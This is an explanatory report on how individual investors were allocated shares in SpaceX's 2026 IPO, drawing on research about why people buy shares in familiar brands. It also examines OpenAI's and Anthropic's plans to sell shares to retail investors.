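The fixed price was unusual. On 1 June SpaceX filed a draft prospectus with blanks for a price range, as in most IPOs, but by 4 June it was advertising a single price. Individuals therefore knew when they ordered what they would pay. But when orders reached four times the supply, SpaceX had no range within which to raise the price.

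Buyers got very little control of the company. SpaceX had roughly 13 billion shares after the IPO, judging from the lock-up figures in its prospectus, so the 20% of the offering that went to individuals was about 1% of the company. The new shares carry one vote each and insiders' shares carry ten, which left Musk with about 82% of the votes.

### Ordering through a broker

SpaceX at first considered selling to small US investors mainly through Morgan Stanley's E\*Trade and leaving out Robinhood and SoFi, according to Bloomberg Law's *E\*Trade in Talks to Lead SpaceX IPO for Retail, Reuters Says* (2026). All three eventually took part, along with Schwab and Fidelity.

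The five brokers set different conditions. The table shows their account minimums, which Sureka of Traders Union also lists, and their rules on flipping, which come from the Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg, IBTimes UK and the Star-Telegram.

| Broker | Account minimum | Counts as flipping | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab | $100,000 | No rule | None |
| Fidelity | $2,000 | Sale within 15 days | Six-month ban from IPOs, rising to a permanent one |
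| Robinhood | None | Sale within 30 days | Two-month ban from IPOs |
| SoFi | None | Sale within 30 days | Permanent ban after a third violation |
| E\*Trade | None | Sale within 30 days | At the broker's discretion |

Schwab's customers needed the most money to take part and were the only ones free to sell immediately. Fidelity had the strictest penalty for repeat offences, a permanent ban tied to the customer's Social Security number, so customers can't avoid the ban by opening a new account.

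Large funds faced no such rules. One asset manager with an allocation of roughly $300 million told Reuters of plans to sell "straight into the open". Wealthy individuals could avoid the rules too. Emil Barr, a 23-year-old entrepreneur, reserved $500,000 of shares through JPMorgan's private bank, which usually requires more than $5 million in assets. He was free to sell immediately, although he said he planned to hold.

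The brokers defend discouraging flipping by saying it helps them get shares in later IPOs, because the banks that run IPOs dislike sharp price falls. That may well be true, but the banks let some hedge funds sell whenever they liked. Ritter told Reuters that funds can do this if they bring a bank enough business.

### What a small order and a large order received

Every eligible customer who asked for shares at the five brokers got at least one, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026). A share cost $135 and gained about $26 on the first day, so customers who got only one had only a small gain.

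Many people received only a fraction of the shares they had asked for, according to *SpaceX IPO leaves retail investors with too few shares*. The brokers have not published a common formula. Individuals ordered over $100 billion of shares and received $15 billion to $17 billion, or about 16% of their orders on average. The range depends on whether the 20% includes the over-allotment shares.

Small orders did better in Britain, where anyone who applied for up to $2,700 of shares got the full amount, according to interactive investor's *SpaceX IPO*. A $2,700 order bought 20 shares, which were worth $3,219 at the end of the first day, a gain of $519.

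Suppose Tom, in Ohio, orders 370 shares for $49,950, and his broker fills 16% of the order. He receives 59 shares for $7,965 and gains $1,531. Tom ordered more than 18 times as many shares as Priya but gained only three times as much. If his broker had favoured small orders, as the British offer did, he would have received fewer than 59 shares.

Filling small orders first spreads the shares among more people, which suits a company that wants many individual shareholders. It also reduces the winner's curse for small investors. Priya would have received her 20 shares whether or not the IPO was popular, while Tom would have received all 370 only if demand from other investors had been low.

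### The offers in Britain and Europe

SpaceX also made public offers in Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan and seven countries of the European Economic Area. South Korea was on the list in April, but the June prospectus did not include a public offer there.

Individuals in Britain ordered shares between 4 and 10 June through investment platforms that used a system run by Marex, a financial services firm. They could hold the shares in tax-free savings accounts and pensions, according to SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026). About 100,000 people bought £271 million of shares, an average of about £2,700, or 27 shares, each.

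SpaceX sold far fewer shares in Europe than it was allowed to. It could sell up to 55,555,555 shares there, worth $7.5 billion or a tenth of the original offering, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). Individuals in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland ordered just under $2.5 billion of shares and received about $600 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Is Said to Allocate $600 Million to European Retail* (2026).

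Europeans got about 24% of what they ordered, compared with a worldwide average of roughly 16%. Their total was small mainly because they ordered so little. Even if SpaceX had filled every European order, they would have had only about 3% of the IPO.

Retail investors in Britain and the rest of Europe together bought less than $1 billion of shares, so well over 90% of the retail allocation must have gone to buyers elsewhere, probably mostly in the United States.

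### Shares for staff and executives' friends

Alongside the retail allocation, SpaceX ran a directed share program for certain employees and for people its executives chose, who could include business contacts, friends and family.

The program covered up to 5% of the shares "offered by this prospectus", according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the preliminary prospectus of 3 June. Bloomberg Law reported this correctly, but Quartz wrongly treated it as 5% of the company. The reserve was about 27.8 million shares, worth $3.75 billion, out of the 555.6 million originally offered. Five percent of the company would have been about 650 million shares, more than SpaceX sold in the entire IPO.

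People in the program had no lock-up, and because SpaceX supplied their names, they didn't have to compete with a broker's other customers for shares. SpaceX did not disclose in its closing announcement how many of the reserved shares they bought, but if they bought all of them, they gained about $720 million on the first day.

It is also unclear which group these shares were counted in. Individuals' 20%, hedge funds' 10% and other institutions' 70% add up to 100%, so the shares are not listed separately. If the 20% includes a fully subscribed directed share program, other retail investors received only about 15% of the IPO, half of what SpaceX had originally discussed.

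Unlike Square's executives, SpaceX's could pick the buyers themselves, which makes the usual worry about favours more serious here.

### The share price since June

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June at $150, 11% above the offer price, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Jumps in First Trades Following Record $75 Billion IPO* (2026). They closed that day at $160.95, according to Michigan Public (2026), for a first-day return of 19%.

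The price kept rising for two more trading days. It then fell 8.3% in two days, leaving it 37% above the offer price on 18 June, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Shares End First Week of Trading Up 37% From IPO Price* (2026), so it must have closed at around $202 on 16 June.

Most of the gain had gone by the autumn. The shares were at $127.44 on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). Percentages in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) imply that they had recovered slightly to close at about $132 on 4 December.

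The table compares someone who bought at the offer price with someone who bought at the opening trade.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Return from $135 | Return from $150 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June (first day's close) | $160.95 | +19% | +7% | Michigan Public |
| 16 June | About $202 | +49% | +34% | Derived from Bloomberg Tax |
| 18 June | About $185 | +37% | +23% | Bloomberg Tax |
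| 28 October | $145.23 | +8% | −3% | EconoTimes |
| 27 November | $127.44 | −6% | −15% | EconoTimes |
| 4 December | About $132 | −2% | −12% | Derived from EconoTimes |

Investors who held their allocated shares had lost money by 4 December, but less than those who bought at the opening trade and held. Priya's 20 shares, which cost $2,700, were worth about $2,640 that day. Someone who had spent $2,700 at the opening trade would have had 18 shares worth about $2,380.

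SpaceX's shares fell 37% between 16 June and 27 November. Shares in every other major technology IPO of the past 15 years also later fell at least 10% from a high, and the average drop was 55%, according to Truist Advisory research cited by Sureka.

The end of the lock-ups may have contributed. Musk agreed not to sell for 366 days, and some other large holders accepted restrictions lasting into 2027. Most of the remaining shareholders, who together held about 4.6 billion shares, were subject to the staged 180-day lock-up. The first batch, released after the second-quarter results, was about 900 million shares, more than were sold in the whole IPO. By 24 October the schedule allowed these shareholders to sell at least 55% of their shares, or about 2.5 billion.

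These figures show how many shares people could sell, which may be more than they actually sold. News about SpaceX's business or the wider market could also account for the decline.

### Whether SpaceX sold its shares too cheaply

The first-day gain on the shares sold in an IPO is known as "money left on the table". SpaceX left $16.6 billion on the table, or $25.95 on each of 638.9 million shares.

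Individuals received about $3.3 billion of this, and institutions the other $13.3 billion. With 30% of the shares, individuals would have gained about $5 billion, so the cut in their allocation moved about $1.7 billion of first-day gains to institutions.

The case that $135 was too low rests mainly on the order book. Before SpaceX confirmed the price, it knew that investors wanted more than four times the shares on sale, but it did not raise the price. Some of those investors did not want to hold the shares for long. If the asset manager who planned to sell at the open got $150 a share, a $300 million allocation earned about $33 million in one morning.

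SpaceX's 19% first-day rise was not remarkable. One commentator told Bloomberg Law that the initial jump was "within the range of normality", and Loughran and Ritter found an average first-day rise of almost 15% in the 1990s before the dot-com boom. The closing price was also higher than what SpaceX could have charged. Only about 5% of its shares could trade that day, so a fairly small number of very keen buyers could push the price up. Finding buyers for all 639 million shares at $160.95 would have been much harder.

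Others thought the shares were too expensive. Barr told Reuters that the underwriters were using individuals as "cannon fodder", because the brokers' 30-day rules made them hold a highly priced stock while funds were free to sell. SpaceX had valued itself at $1.25 trillion when it merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, and sought a valuation of about $1.75 trillion four months later. At the 4 December price, the shares sold in the IPO were worth about $1.9 billion less than buyers had paid.

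The December price is poor evidence of a mistake in June, though, because nobody could have known in June what would happen in between. The orders and the first week of trading are better evidence, and they suggest that SpaceX could have charged somewhat more. But SpaceX had little reason to mind, because it sold such a small part of itself that the $16.6 billion came to less than 1% of its value of over $2 trillion.

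### Whether individuals held their shares

SpaceX sold so much to individuals mainly because it expected them to hold their shares, and there seems to be no public data on whether they did. Reuters reported that Barr, an individual investor, intended to keep his shares, while the asset manager intended to sell. Both plans fit SpaceX's theory, but two stated intentions are very weak evidence, and Barr was not a typical small investor.

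The brokers' rules make the theory hard to test. A Robinhood customer may have kept her shares for 30 days because she admired Musk or because she wanted to keep her chance of buying into OpenAI or Anthropic. Comparing Schwab's customers with those of other brokers would help, because Schwab let its customers sell freely, although they were also richer than most. The brokers would have the necessary records, but none appears to have published them.

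The rules also put small investors at a disadvantage to institutions. Funds that track share indexes can start buying a large company's shares within five to ten trading days of its listing, whatever the price. Institutions could sell to these funds, but most small investors had to wait until that demand had passed or accept a penalty.

In hindsight, selling early was sometimes worth the penalty. If Tom had bought through Robinhood and sold his 59 shares at the close on 16 June, he would have made about $3,900 and lost access to IPOs for two months. If he had kept to the rule and still held the shares in December, he would have been down about $180.

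## Why individuals buy shares in brands they know

Friar said that everybody wants to own part of a rocket company, and that it helps to be a consumer brand. These are separate claims, since hardly anyone who ordered SpaceX shares can have been a customer of its rockets. Some buyers may have liked Starlink, the satellite internet service that SpaceX sells to households. Others may have admired Musk, expected a quick profit or kept hearing about the IPO.

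Decades of research on individual investors support a modest version of Friar's claim. People are more likely to own shares in companies they know or buy from. But most customers never become shareholders, and those who do don't seem to earn higher returns as a result.

### What each explanation predicts

An investor may buy shares in a well-known company because it has caught her attention, it feels familiar, she likes it as a customer, or she believes she understands it better than other investors do. She may have all four reasons, but each leads to different predictions about who buys and what they do next.

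| Reason for buying | Who should buy | What they should do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Anyone who saw the news, customer or not | Nothing unusual, since people already know about the shares they own |
| Familiarity | People who live near the company or often come across it | Hold the shares, and own few unfamiliar ones |
| Liking it as a customer | Customers, especially long-standing ones | Hold the shares, and perhaps buy more from the company |
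| Belief in superior understanding | People who think they know the business well | Trade on what they know, selling as well as buying |

A buyer has grounds to expect a higher return only if she believes she understands the company better than other investors do, and is right. Buyers' motives matter to the company mainly because customers who are fond of the brand have a reason to keep their shares after the publicity fades, unlike people who bought because of it.

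### Attention

Individuals can choose from thousands of companies when they buy shares, but when they sell, they usually choose from the few they own. Barber and Odean (2008), in *All That Glitters*, argued that attention should therefore affect buying much more than selling. People choose among the shares they have noticed and rarely buy others.

Barber and Odean tested this on trading records from three brokers and from professional fund managers. The largest discount broker's records covered 78,000 households from 1991 to 1996. The researchers couldn't observe which companies investors were thinking about each day, so they looked for signs that a company had attracted attention: unusually heavy trading, a large price change the day before, or a mention in the news.

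Overall, the discount broker's customers made about 1.2 purchases for every sale. The ratio was nearly two for shares in the top 5% for unusual trading volume and for shares among the previous day's worst 5% of performers, so people weren't just buying on good news. Professionals' buying was least affected by how much attention a share was getting.

These results could explain why individuals bought so much Tesla stock in March 2025, when its sales and share price were both falling, even if those buyers felt no affection for the company. They also complicate Friar's claim, because a large IPO gets heavy news coverage whether or not consumers use the company's products. Strong demand from individuals therefore doesn't show that the brand attracted them.

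### Familiarity

Attention comes and goes within days, but people can know a company for most of their lives. In *Familiarity Breeds Investment*, Huberman (2001) studied the effect of familiarity using the seven large regional telephone companies created by the 1984 breakup of AT&T. Each was the main provider in its own part of the United States. They suited the study well because all seven traded on the New York Stock Exchange, so a person in Georgia could buy shares in any of them as easily as in the local one.

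People strongly preferred their local company. In late 1996, it had more shareholder accounts than any of the other six in Washington, D.C., and in every state the companies served except Montana, 46 states in all. About two in seven accounts were with the local company, compared with the one in seven expected if location made no difference. Accounts with the local company were also larger, averaging about $13,800, compared with $8,900 for the others.

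Under standard investment theory, people would spread their risk better by owning shares in one of the other six regional telephone companies instead of their own. The local company does well when the region does well, which is also when local people's jobs and houses are safest.

Huberman did not think local people knew anything useful about their telephone company, because someone with better information should find as many reasons to sell as to buy. Yet in every state, the local company had at least as many shareholder accounts as the average outside company. Shareholders who believed they had an edge would also trade often, but people who invest in the familiar mostly seem to buy and hold.

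Huberman's data can't separate familiarity from liking, though, since most people in each region were also the local company's customers. His example of Texas municipal bonds avoids this problem. Twenty-one mutual funds held only these bonds in 1997, with about $500 million between them. People usually buy their own state's bonds to avoid state income tax, but Texas doesn't have one. Huberman attributed the funds' popularity partly to Texan patriotism. Municipal bonds have no products for investors to like, so familiarity can evidently attract money without a brand.

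### Advertising and famous names

Advertising makes a company familiar to people who don't live near it. *Advertising, Breadth of Ownership, and Liquidity* (Grullon, Kanatas and Weston, 2004) found that, among otherwise similar companies, those that spent more on advertising had more shareholders and their shares were easier to trade. They had more institutional shareholders as well as more individual ones, which suggests that amateurs aren't the only investors who respond to a famous name.

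Frieder and Subrahmanyam (2005), in *Brand Perceptions and the Market for Common Stock*, measured the percentage of each company's shares that institutions owned, rather than the number of shareholders. Institutions owned a lower percentage of companies with highly visible brands, even after allowing for other influences on their holdings. This is compatible with those companies having more institutional shareholders. If a company goes from 100 institutions owning 70% of its shares to 150 owning 60%, individuals' portion has still grown.

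Frieder and Subrahmanyam concluded that individuals prefer companies whose products they recognise. But when institutions own less of a company, individuals must own more of it, so high individual ownership may reflect the institutions' choices instead. Institutions may avoid famous brands because they think enthusiastic individuals have made the shares too expensive, or for reasons unrelated to the brand, as some did with Tesla.

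It is also hard to tell whether advertising attracts shareholders or whether companies that advertise heavily are attractive for other reasons. Tracking companies over time helps a little. Dong Lou, writing for the London School of Economics, reports that when companies increased their advertising, individuals bought more of their shares and the price rose unusually fast, but later returns were lower. A promising new product could explain both the advertising and the buying, but it would less easily explain the poor returns that followed.

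### Customers who become shareholders

Keloharju, Knüpfer and Linnainmaa (2012), in *Do Investors Buy What They Know?*, could match people's shopping to their shares, which none of these other studies could do. They combined Finland's register of every investor's shareholdings and trades with stock exchange records of which broker each person had used. Eight brokers were themselves listed companies between 1995 and 2002, so the researchers could check whether people owned shares in their own broker.

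About 18% of a broker's customers owned its shares, compared with under 5% of other investors. Much of this gap came from differences between brokers and between investors. After adjusting for these, Keloharju and colleagues estimated that a customer had a 13.4% chance of owning the shares, compared with 6.9% for other investors. In the comparison that best adjusted for differences between people, customers who owned shares also had about 13% more money in them than other owners did.

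People who had used a broker for longer were more likely to own its shares. The chance of owning them was 8.6% for people who had not used the broker in the past year, 13.3% for those who had started using it in the past six months, and 19% for those who had used it in both halves of the year. It was 14.2% for people who had recently stopped. Customers also closed out their holdings at a rate about 14% below that of other owners.

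The best evidence that becoming a customer leads people to buy a company's shares comes from two mergers. In 2000 and 2001, two listed insurance companies took over investment banks that had brokerage businesses, so the brokers' customers became customers of the insurers without choosing to. Their chance of buying the insurer's shares rose by 1.5 percentage points relative to other investors', in a sample where the average chance was 1.8%. This helps to rule out the possibility that a liking for banks explains both using a broker and buying its shares. But there were only two mergers, and the insurers may have started marketing to their new customers, who may have bought shares without feeling any warmth towards them.

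Keloharju and colleagues then tested the rival explanations. Across 131 results announcements, customers traded their broker's shares no more than other investors did just beforehand, which suggests they didn't think they understood the company unusually well. Attention might explain why customers bought the shares, but not why they were slow to sell shares they already knew they owned. The researchers concluded that customers got some satisfaction from owning the shares, much as a fan might from owning part of a football club.

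They reached this conclusion mostly by elimination and may have missed an explanation. Brokers, for example, could have recommended their own shares to customers. The strongest evidence against this is that the same pattern appeared among car owners, since car dealers have little reason to recommend shares. Ford owners were 83% more likely than other car owners to own Ford shares. Saab owners were 51% more likely to own shares in Metso, the listed company that owned the firm that assembled the cars. Metso did not share the Saab name, so the name on the product can't be the whole explanation.

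The car figures also show that few customers were shareholders. Only 0.34% of Ford owners held Ford shares, almost twice the 0.19% rate among other car owners. It is therefore not surprising that under 1% of Square's merchants bought shares in its IPO. At such rates, a company with hundreds of millions of users could find a great many shareholders among them, but they would be a small minority.

Keloharju and colleagues found no sign that customers who like a company will pay more for its shares. When customers placed orders to buy shares in their own broker at a stated price, they bid about as close to the market price as other investors did. A popular brand may bring in more orders without making any one investor willing to pay a higher price, although more orders can themselves push the price up.

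### Whether owning shares makes customers more loyal

Companies that sell shares to customers usually hope that owning the shares will make people buy more of the product. This is hard to test because, as with Square's merchants, the people who buy shares may already have been keener customers. Bernard and colleagues (2018), in *Investor Behavior and the Benefits of Direct Stock Ownership*, call this a key challenge for research on the subject. To address it, they gave 280 graduate students randomly assigned shares in Starbucks, Microsoft, Procter & Gamble or 3M. Among coffee drinkers, those who got Starbucks shares later reported buying more from Starbucks, according to a summary by Medina, Mittal and Pagel (2021) in *The Effect of Stock Ownership on Individual Spending and Loyalty*.

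Medina and colleagues studied card payments by about 9,000 users of Bumped, an American app that rewarded shoppers with stock. Users linked their bank cards and chose a favourite company in each of 34 categories, such as coffee or groceries. Whenever they shopped at one of these companies, they received shares in it worth 0.5% to 2% of what they spent.

Bumped put people who signed up on a waiting list for an average of four and a half months, then admitted them in batches in the order they had joined. They didn't know when their turn would come, so they could hardly have timed their accounts to open just when they planned to do a lot of shopping. Medina and colleagues compared each person's spending before and after the account opened, including only those who opened it within a week of being invited.

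Spending at the chosen stores rose by about 40%, or $23 a week, and stayed higher for at least three months. The rewards averaged only $1.12 a week, which seems too little to explain the increase. Earlier research on cash-back offers had found that each extra dollar offered produced about $3.51 of spending, while each dollar of Bumped's stock was associated with about $20. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two figures come from different companies' customers. A better test would have given some Bumped users cash instead of shares.

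The design also has a weakness, because users chose their favourite stores themselves when their accounts opened, even though the waiting list made the opening date close to random. Someone who had just moved next door to a Target could choose Target, and her spending there would have risen anyway. Spending at the chosen stores did seem to be rising slightly before the accounts opened, but the increase was not statistically significant.

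Some users also received a one-off gift of shares, usually worth $5 or $10, in companies such as McDonald's or the oil company Chevron. Bumped hadn't advertised the gifts, so nobody could have joined to get one. Weekly spending at the company whose shares they received roughly doubled, but the average user had spent so little there that the increase was about $1 a week. Over the eight weeks that Medina and colleagues measured, that came to around $8 in extra sales for a gift that cost $10 on average.

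Bumped's rewards probably have a larger effect than buying shares in an IPO would. Customers earn the rewards, which act as a small discount, each time they shop at the store. An IPO investor gets shares only once and doesn't earn more by buying from the company. People may also feel grateful for the rewards because they are a gift, and they can't lose money on them. IPO investors can lose money and come to resent the company, as Vonage's customers did.

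Inherited shares are closer to an ordinary holding because they come with no discount and are not a reward for shopping. Keloharju and colleagues looked at Finns who inherited a bank's shares or received them as a gift. Their chance of using that bank as a broker rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to other banks, from a base of about 20%. The effect was not statistically significant for inheritances alone. Owning shares had a weaker effect on becoming a customer than being a customer had on buying shares, and these people had not paid for their shares either.

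In a survey of Bumped's users, 68% said they felt more loyal to the companies whose stock they received, and 16% said they had paid more for something because they were part owners. The users had chosen to join an app that gives out shares, so a random group of customers would probably be less enthusiastic. Loyalty to a shop also differs somewhat from the trust that Friar hoped AI companies would gain, because a person can become attached to a product without learning anything new about whether it is safe.

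### Whether familiar shares pay

In Finland, Keloharju and colleagues found almost no difference between what brokers' customers and non-customers earned from trading the brokers' shares. Customers might have had an advantage if using a company's products helped them notice before others that the company was improving or getting worse. With only eight brokers and a few years of data, the researchers could have missed a small advantage, but they would probably have found a large one.

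This result suggests that buying shares in a familiar company does not hurt returns. Buying shares in a company that is in the news looks worse. *Resolving a Paradox*, by Barber, Lin and Odean, tested a strategy of buying the fifth of shares that individuals were buying most heavily and betting against the fifth they were selling most heavily. The strategy lost 14.8% a year among shares that individuals traded a lot, but gained 6.6% a year among other shares.

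Individuals' choices were good on average if every company counts equally, but individuals lost money because they put so much of it into attention-grabbing shares that then did badly. Barber and colleagues also found that people making smaller trades concentrated more on these shares and did worse. The 14.8% loss combines the poor returns on what people bought with the good returns on what they sold, so it is not what a typical person lost. It is still discouraging for first-time investors buying shares in a company they have been reading about.

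Fame might reduce a company's returns to shareholders because more people bid for shares in a company they know, which raises the price, and a buyer who pays more earns less from the same future profits. Fang and Peress (2009), in *Media Coverage and the Cross-section of Stock Returns*, found that companies with no media coverage earned their shareholders more than heavily covered ones, even after allowing for known kinds of risk. The gap was wider among small companies and those with many individual owners.

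A well-known brand can therefore help a company at its new shareholders' expense. Famous companies can still be good investments, and Tesla's early shareholders made money. But their gains came from a rise in the business's value that few people had expected, and by the time a company is a household name, its share price usually reflects its popularity.

### What it does to diversification

Risk matters as well as returns, because a person who owns shares in very few companies can lose a great deal if one of them fails. Finnish investors who owned shares in their own broker held an average of 5.1 stocks, while those who owned shares in another broker held 5.5. Keloharju and colleagues took this as a sign that people who prefer familiar companies diversify less.

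The difference is real but hardly matters. Suppose each stock has a standard deviation of 40% a year, a measure of how widely its returns vary, and that any two stocks have a correlation of 0.3, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together but only loosely. With equal amounts in *n* stocks, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is

40% × √(1/*n* + 0.3 × (1 − 1/*n*)).

This gives 40% for one stock, 26.5% for 5.1 stocks, 26.1% for 5.5 stocks and 22.2% for a fund with 100 stocks. Both groups of Finns were taking more risk than they needed to, and those who bought their own broker's shares took only slightly more than the other group.

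The share of a person's money in the favourite stock matters more. If someone owns five stocks, keeps half her money in one and splits the rest equally, her portfolio's returns have a standard deviation of about 29%. Huberman's telephone shareholders may have had a similar concentration in one stock. Individuals who held BellSouth shares directly had an average of $16,000 in the company. Among American families with incomes between $50,000 and $100,000 that owned any stocks, the median holding, including funds, was $21,300. These figures describe different groups, and a few large accounts can raise an average, but they suggest that many households had a large part of their savings in the local telephone company.

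Familiarity may also lead people to underestimate this risk. Huberman cites a 1995 survey in which 803 American workers with retirement plans rated their employer's stock as safer than a fund holding many companies. If people make the same mistake about brands they use every day, they may put more money into a familiar company than into an unfamiliar one with identical prospects. The risk is small for a customer who buys $135 of SpaceX shares, but not for one who invests half her savings.

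### What drew people to SpaceX

Individuals' heavy demand for SpaceX shares fits every explanation. It could reflect the company's products, its founder or the hope of profit.

A researcher could test whether the products mattered by matching Starlink's customer records with brokerage accounts, as Keloharju and colleagues did with brokers and cars in Finland. If the products mattered, subscribers should have ordered more shares than similar households without Starlink, and long-standing subscribers more than new ones. If some households were still waiting for the service, it would be better to compare them with new subscribers, because both groups had shown the same interest in the product.

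Musk's influence is easier to isolate than most founders' because he also runs Tesla, which sells different products from SpaceX. If he was the attraction, Tesla's shareholders should have been unusually keen to buy SpaceX shares. They might simply like risky technology companies, though, so it would help to know whether they had also bought Rocket Lab, a listed rocket company that Musk doesn't run. If individuals bought or sold SpaceX shares after news about Musk that didn't affect its business, that would also suggest he was the attraction.

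People who mainly wanted a profit would probably have ordered shares in any IPO that looked likely to jump, even if the company sold nothing to consumers. Brokers could look for this pattern in their customers' past orders. If SpaceX had offered a price range, brokers could also have compared how quickly customers dropped out as the price rose, since admirers would presumably have done so more slowly than bargain hunters. SpaceX's fixed price of $135 ruled out that comparison.

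The number of people who still own SpaceX shares would be a less reliable guide to loyalty. Barber and Odean cite earlier research showing that investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. By December SpaceX was trading slightly below its offer price, so some who had held on since June may have been loyal to the company, and others may have been reluctant to sell at a loss.

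## OpenAI's plan to sell to individuals, and the arguments over it

If customers are more likely than other people to buy a company's shares, OpenAI has an unusually large pool of potential buyers. It claims 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying subscribers, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026). So far, though, it has sold shares directly only to wealthy individuals and has announced almost nothing about how it would sell them to anyone else.

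### The private sale and the ARK funds

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. It had aimed to raise $1 billion from individuals but raised over $3 billion from them, about 2.5% of the total. These investors were wealthy clients of three "very large banks", according to an Axios report cited in Morningstar's *Retail Investors Gain Pre-IPO Access to OpenAI via ARK ETFs*.

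Most people could not have taken part, because companies usually limit private sales in the United States to "accredited investors". An individual generally qualifies with an income above $200,000 a year or wealth above $1 million, not counting their home. Banks often require more than this of their private clients.

OpenAI also agreed to place some shares in several exchange-traded funds run by Cathie Wood's firm, ARK Invest. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy into these funds, but US rules generally stop the funds from putting more than 15% of their assets into investments that are hard to sell, which usually include shares in private companies. Someone who puts $1,000 into one of the funds therefore gets at most about $150 of OpenAI, and probably much less.

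OpenAI said the arrangement would let more people "share in the upside economics of OpenAI and the AI era". Emily Zheng, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Morningstar that selling through banks and funds also lets OpenAI accept many investors without the paperwork of making each one a direct shareholder.

The $3 billion is weak evidence that ordinary ChatGPT users want shares. If the average purchase was $250,000, about 12,000 people bought, or one for every 100,000 weekly users. The buyers' banks had also offered them a scarce investment before an expected IPO, which might have appealed to them whether or not they used ChatGPT.

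Wealthy investors' enthusiasm doesn't seem to have lasted. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that when OpenAI sought more money in the autumn at a 47% higher valuation, one adviser to rich clients told the Financial Times that none of them was interested. That is only one adviser, but Kitson mentions others who called the lack of interest unprecedented.

### The filing and the timetable

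On 8 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially submitted its IPO paperwork to the SEC. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were advising it on a listing that could come as soon as the autumn, but OpenAI had not decided when to list and said it might stay private longer (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft before the public can read it. The company must publish the filing at least 15 days before its roadshow, when it pitches the shares to investors.

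On 19 August Friar told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing fast. She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion gave the company flexibility on timing, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

A month later OpenAI was trying to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors balked, and by the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. It had raised $11 billion by early November, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). On 1 December the round was still open and OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

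Kitson attributes the delay to the IPO of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, on 19 November. The dates don't fit this explanation well, because Friar had already named 2027 in August. Two weeks before Anthropic listed, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Anthropic's IPO may have ended any hope OpenAI still had of listing sooner.

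As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have announced what percentage of the IPO individuals will get, which brokers will sell the shares, or whether ChatGPT users will have their own program. OpenAI plans a "retail offering" in the current round, as Dina reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026), but this is another private sale to wealthy people, so it doesn't fulfil Friar's promise about the IPO.

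OpenAI may still plan to sell shares to individuals, even though it has given few details. Anthropic revealed very little about its own plans to sell to individuals until a few weeks before its shares began trading.

### What Anthropic offered individuals

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, disclosed only that its banks might set aside shares for their online brokerage customers. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that the company was considering setting aside 15% to 20% of the IPO for individuals, with JPMorgan leading the US part of the sale (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*).

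Anthropic's final prospectus put the retail allocation at less than 20%, including sales abroad, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reported that the actual figure was about 15%. The brokers included Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi and E\*Trade, the same five that sold SpaceX's shares. Anthropic described no directed share program, so customers who used its Claude models got no special access.

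If that is right, individuals bought about 147 million of the original 980 million shares, for $12.2 billion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the $83 offer price, so individuals gained about $2.1 billion. Anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 was down 13% by the close, according to prices in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

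SpaceX's retail allocation also ended up smaller than early reports suggested. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if someone close to OpenAI's IPO tells reporters that individuals may get "up to" some percentage, the actual share will probably be lower.

### How far an allocation would stretch

The table shows what different reserves for individuals would amount to if OpenAI's IPO raised $80 billion, using 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers. SpaceX's IPO raised $75 billion and Anthropic's $81.3 billion before the over-allotment options, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

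| Part of the IPO reserved | Value | Per weekly user | Per paying subscriber | Buyers, if each spends $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (usual limit for a directed share program) | $4 billion | $3 | $40 | 4 million |
| 15% (Anthropic) | $12 billion | $10 | $120 | 12 million |
| 20% (SpaceX) | $16 billion | $13 | $160 | 16 million |
| 30% (SpaceX's first plan) | $24 billion | $20 | $240 | 24 million |

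Even the largest of these would make only 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users shareholders, assuming every buyer used ChatGPT. A 5% program open to all users would offer half as much per user as Square's offered per active merchant. Limiting the program to paying subscribers would make the amounts more useful but favour people who can already afford a subscription.

The $80 billion figure may be too high, because OpenAI has found it hard to raise $20 billion privately. If the IPO raised $40 billion, every amount in the table would halve.

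### Whether demand is a reason to sell

The first part of the case for a retail allocation is that individuals want the shares. The best evidence is SpaceX's IPO, which drew more than $100 billion of orders from individuals. Its buyers included people with ordinary brokerage accounts, whereas the buyers in OpenAI's private sale did not. But the orders show demand for SpaceX rather than OpenAI, and individuals placed them in June, before AI stocks fell in the autumn.

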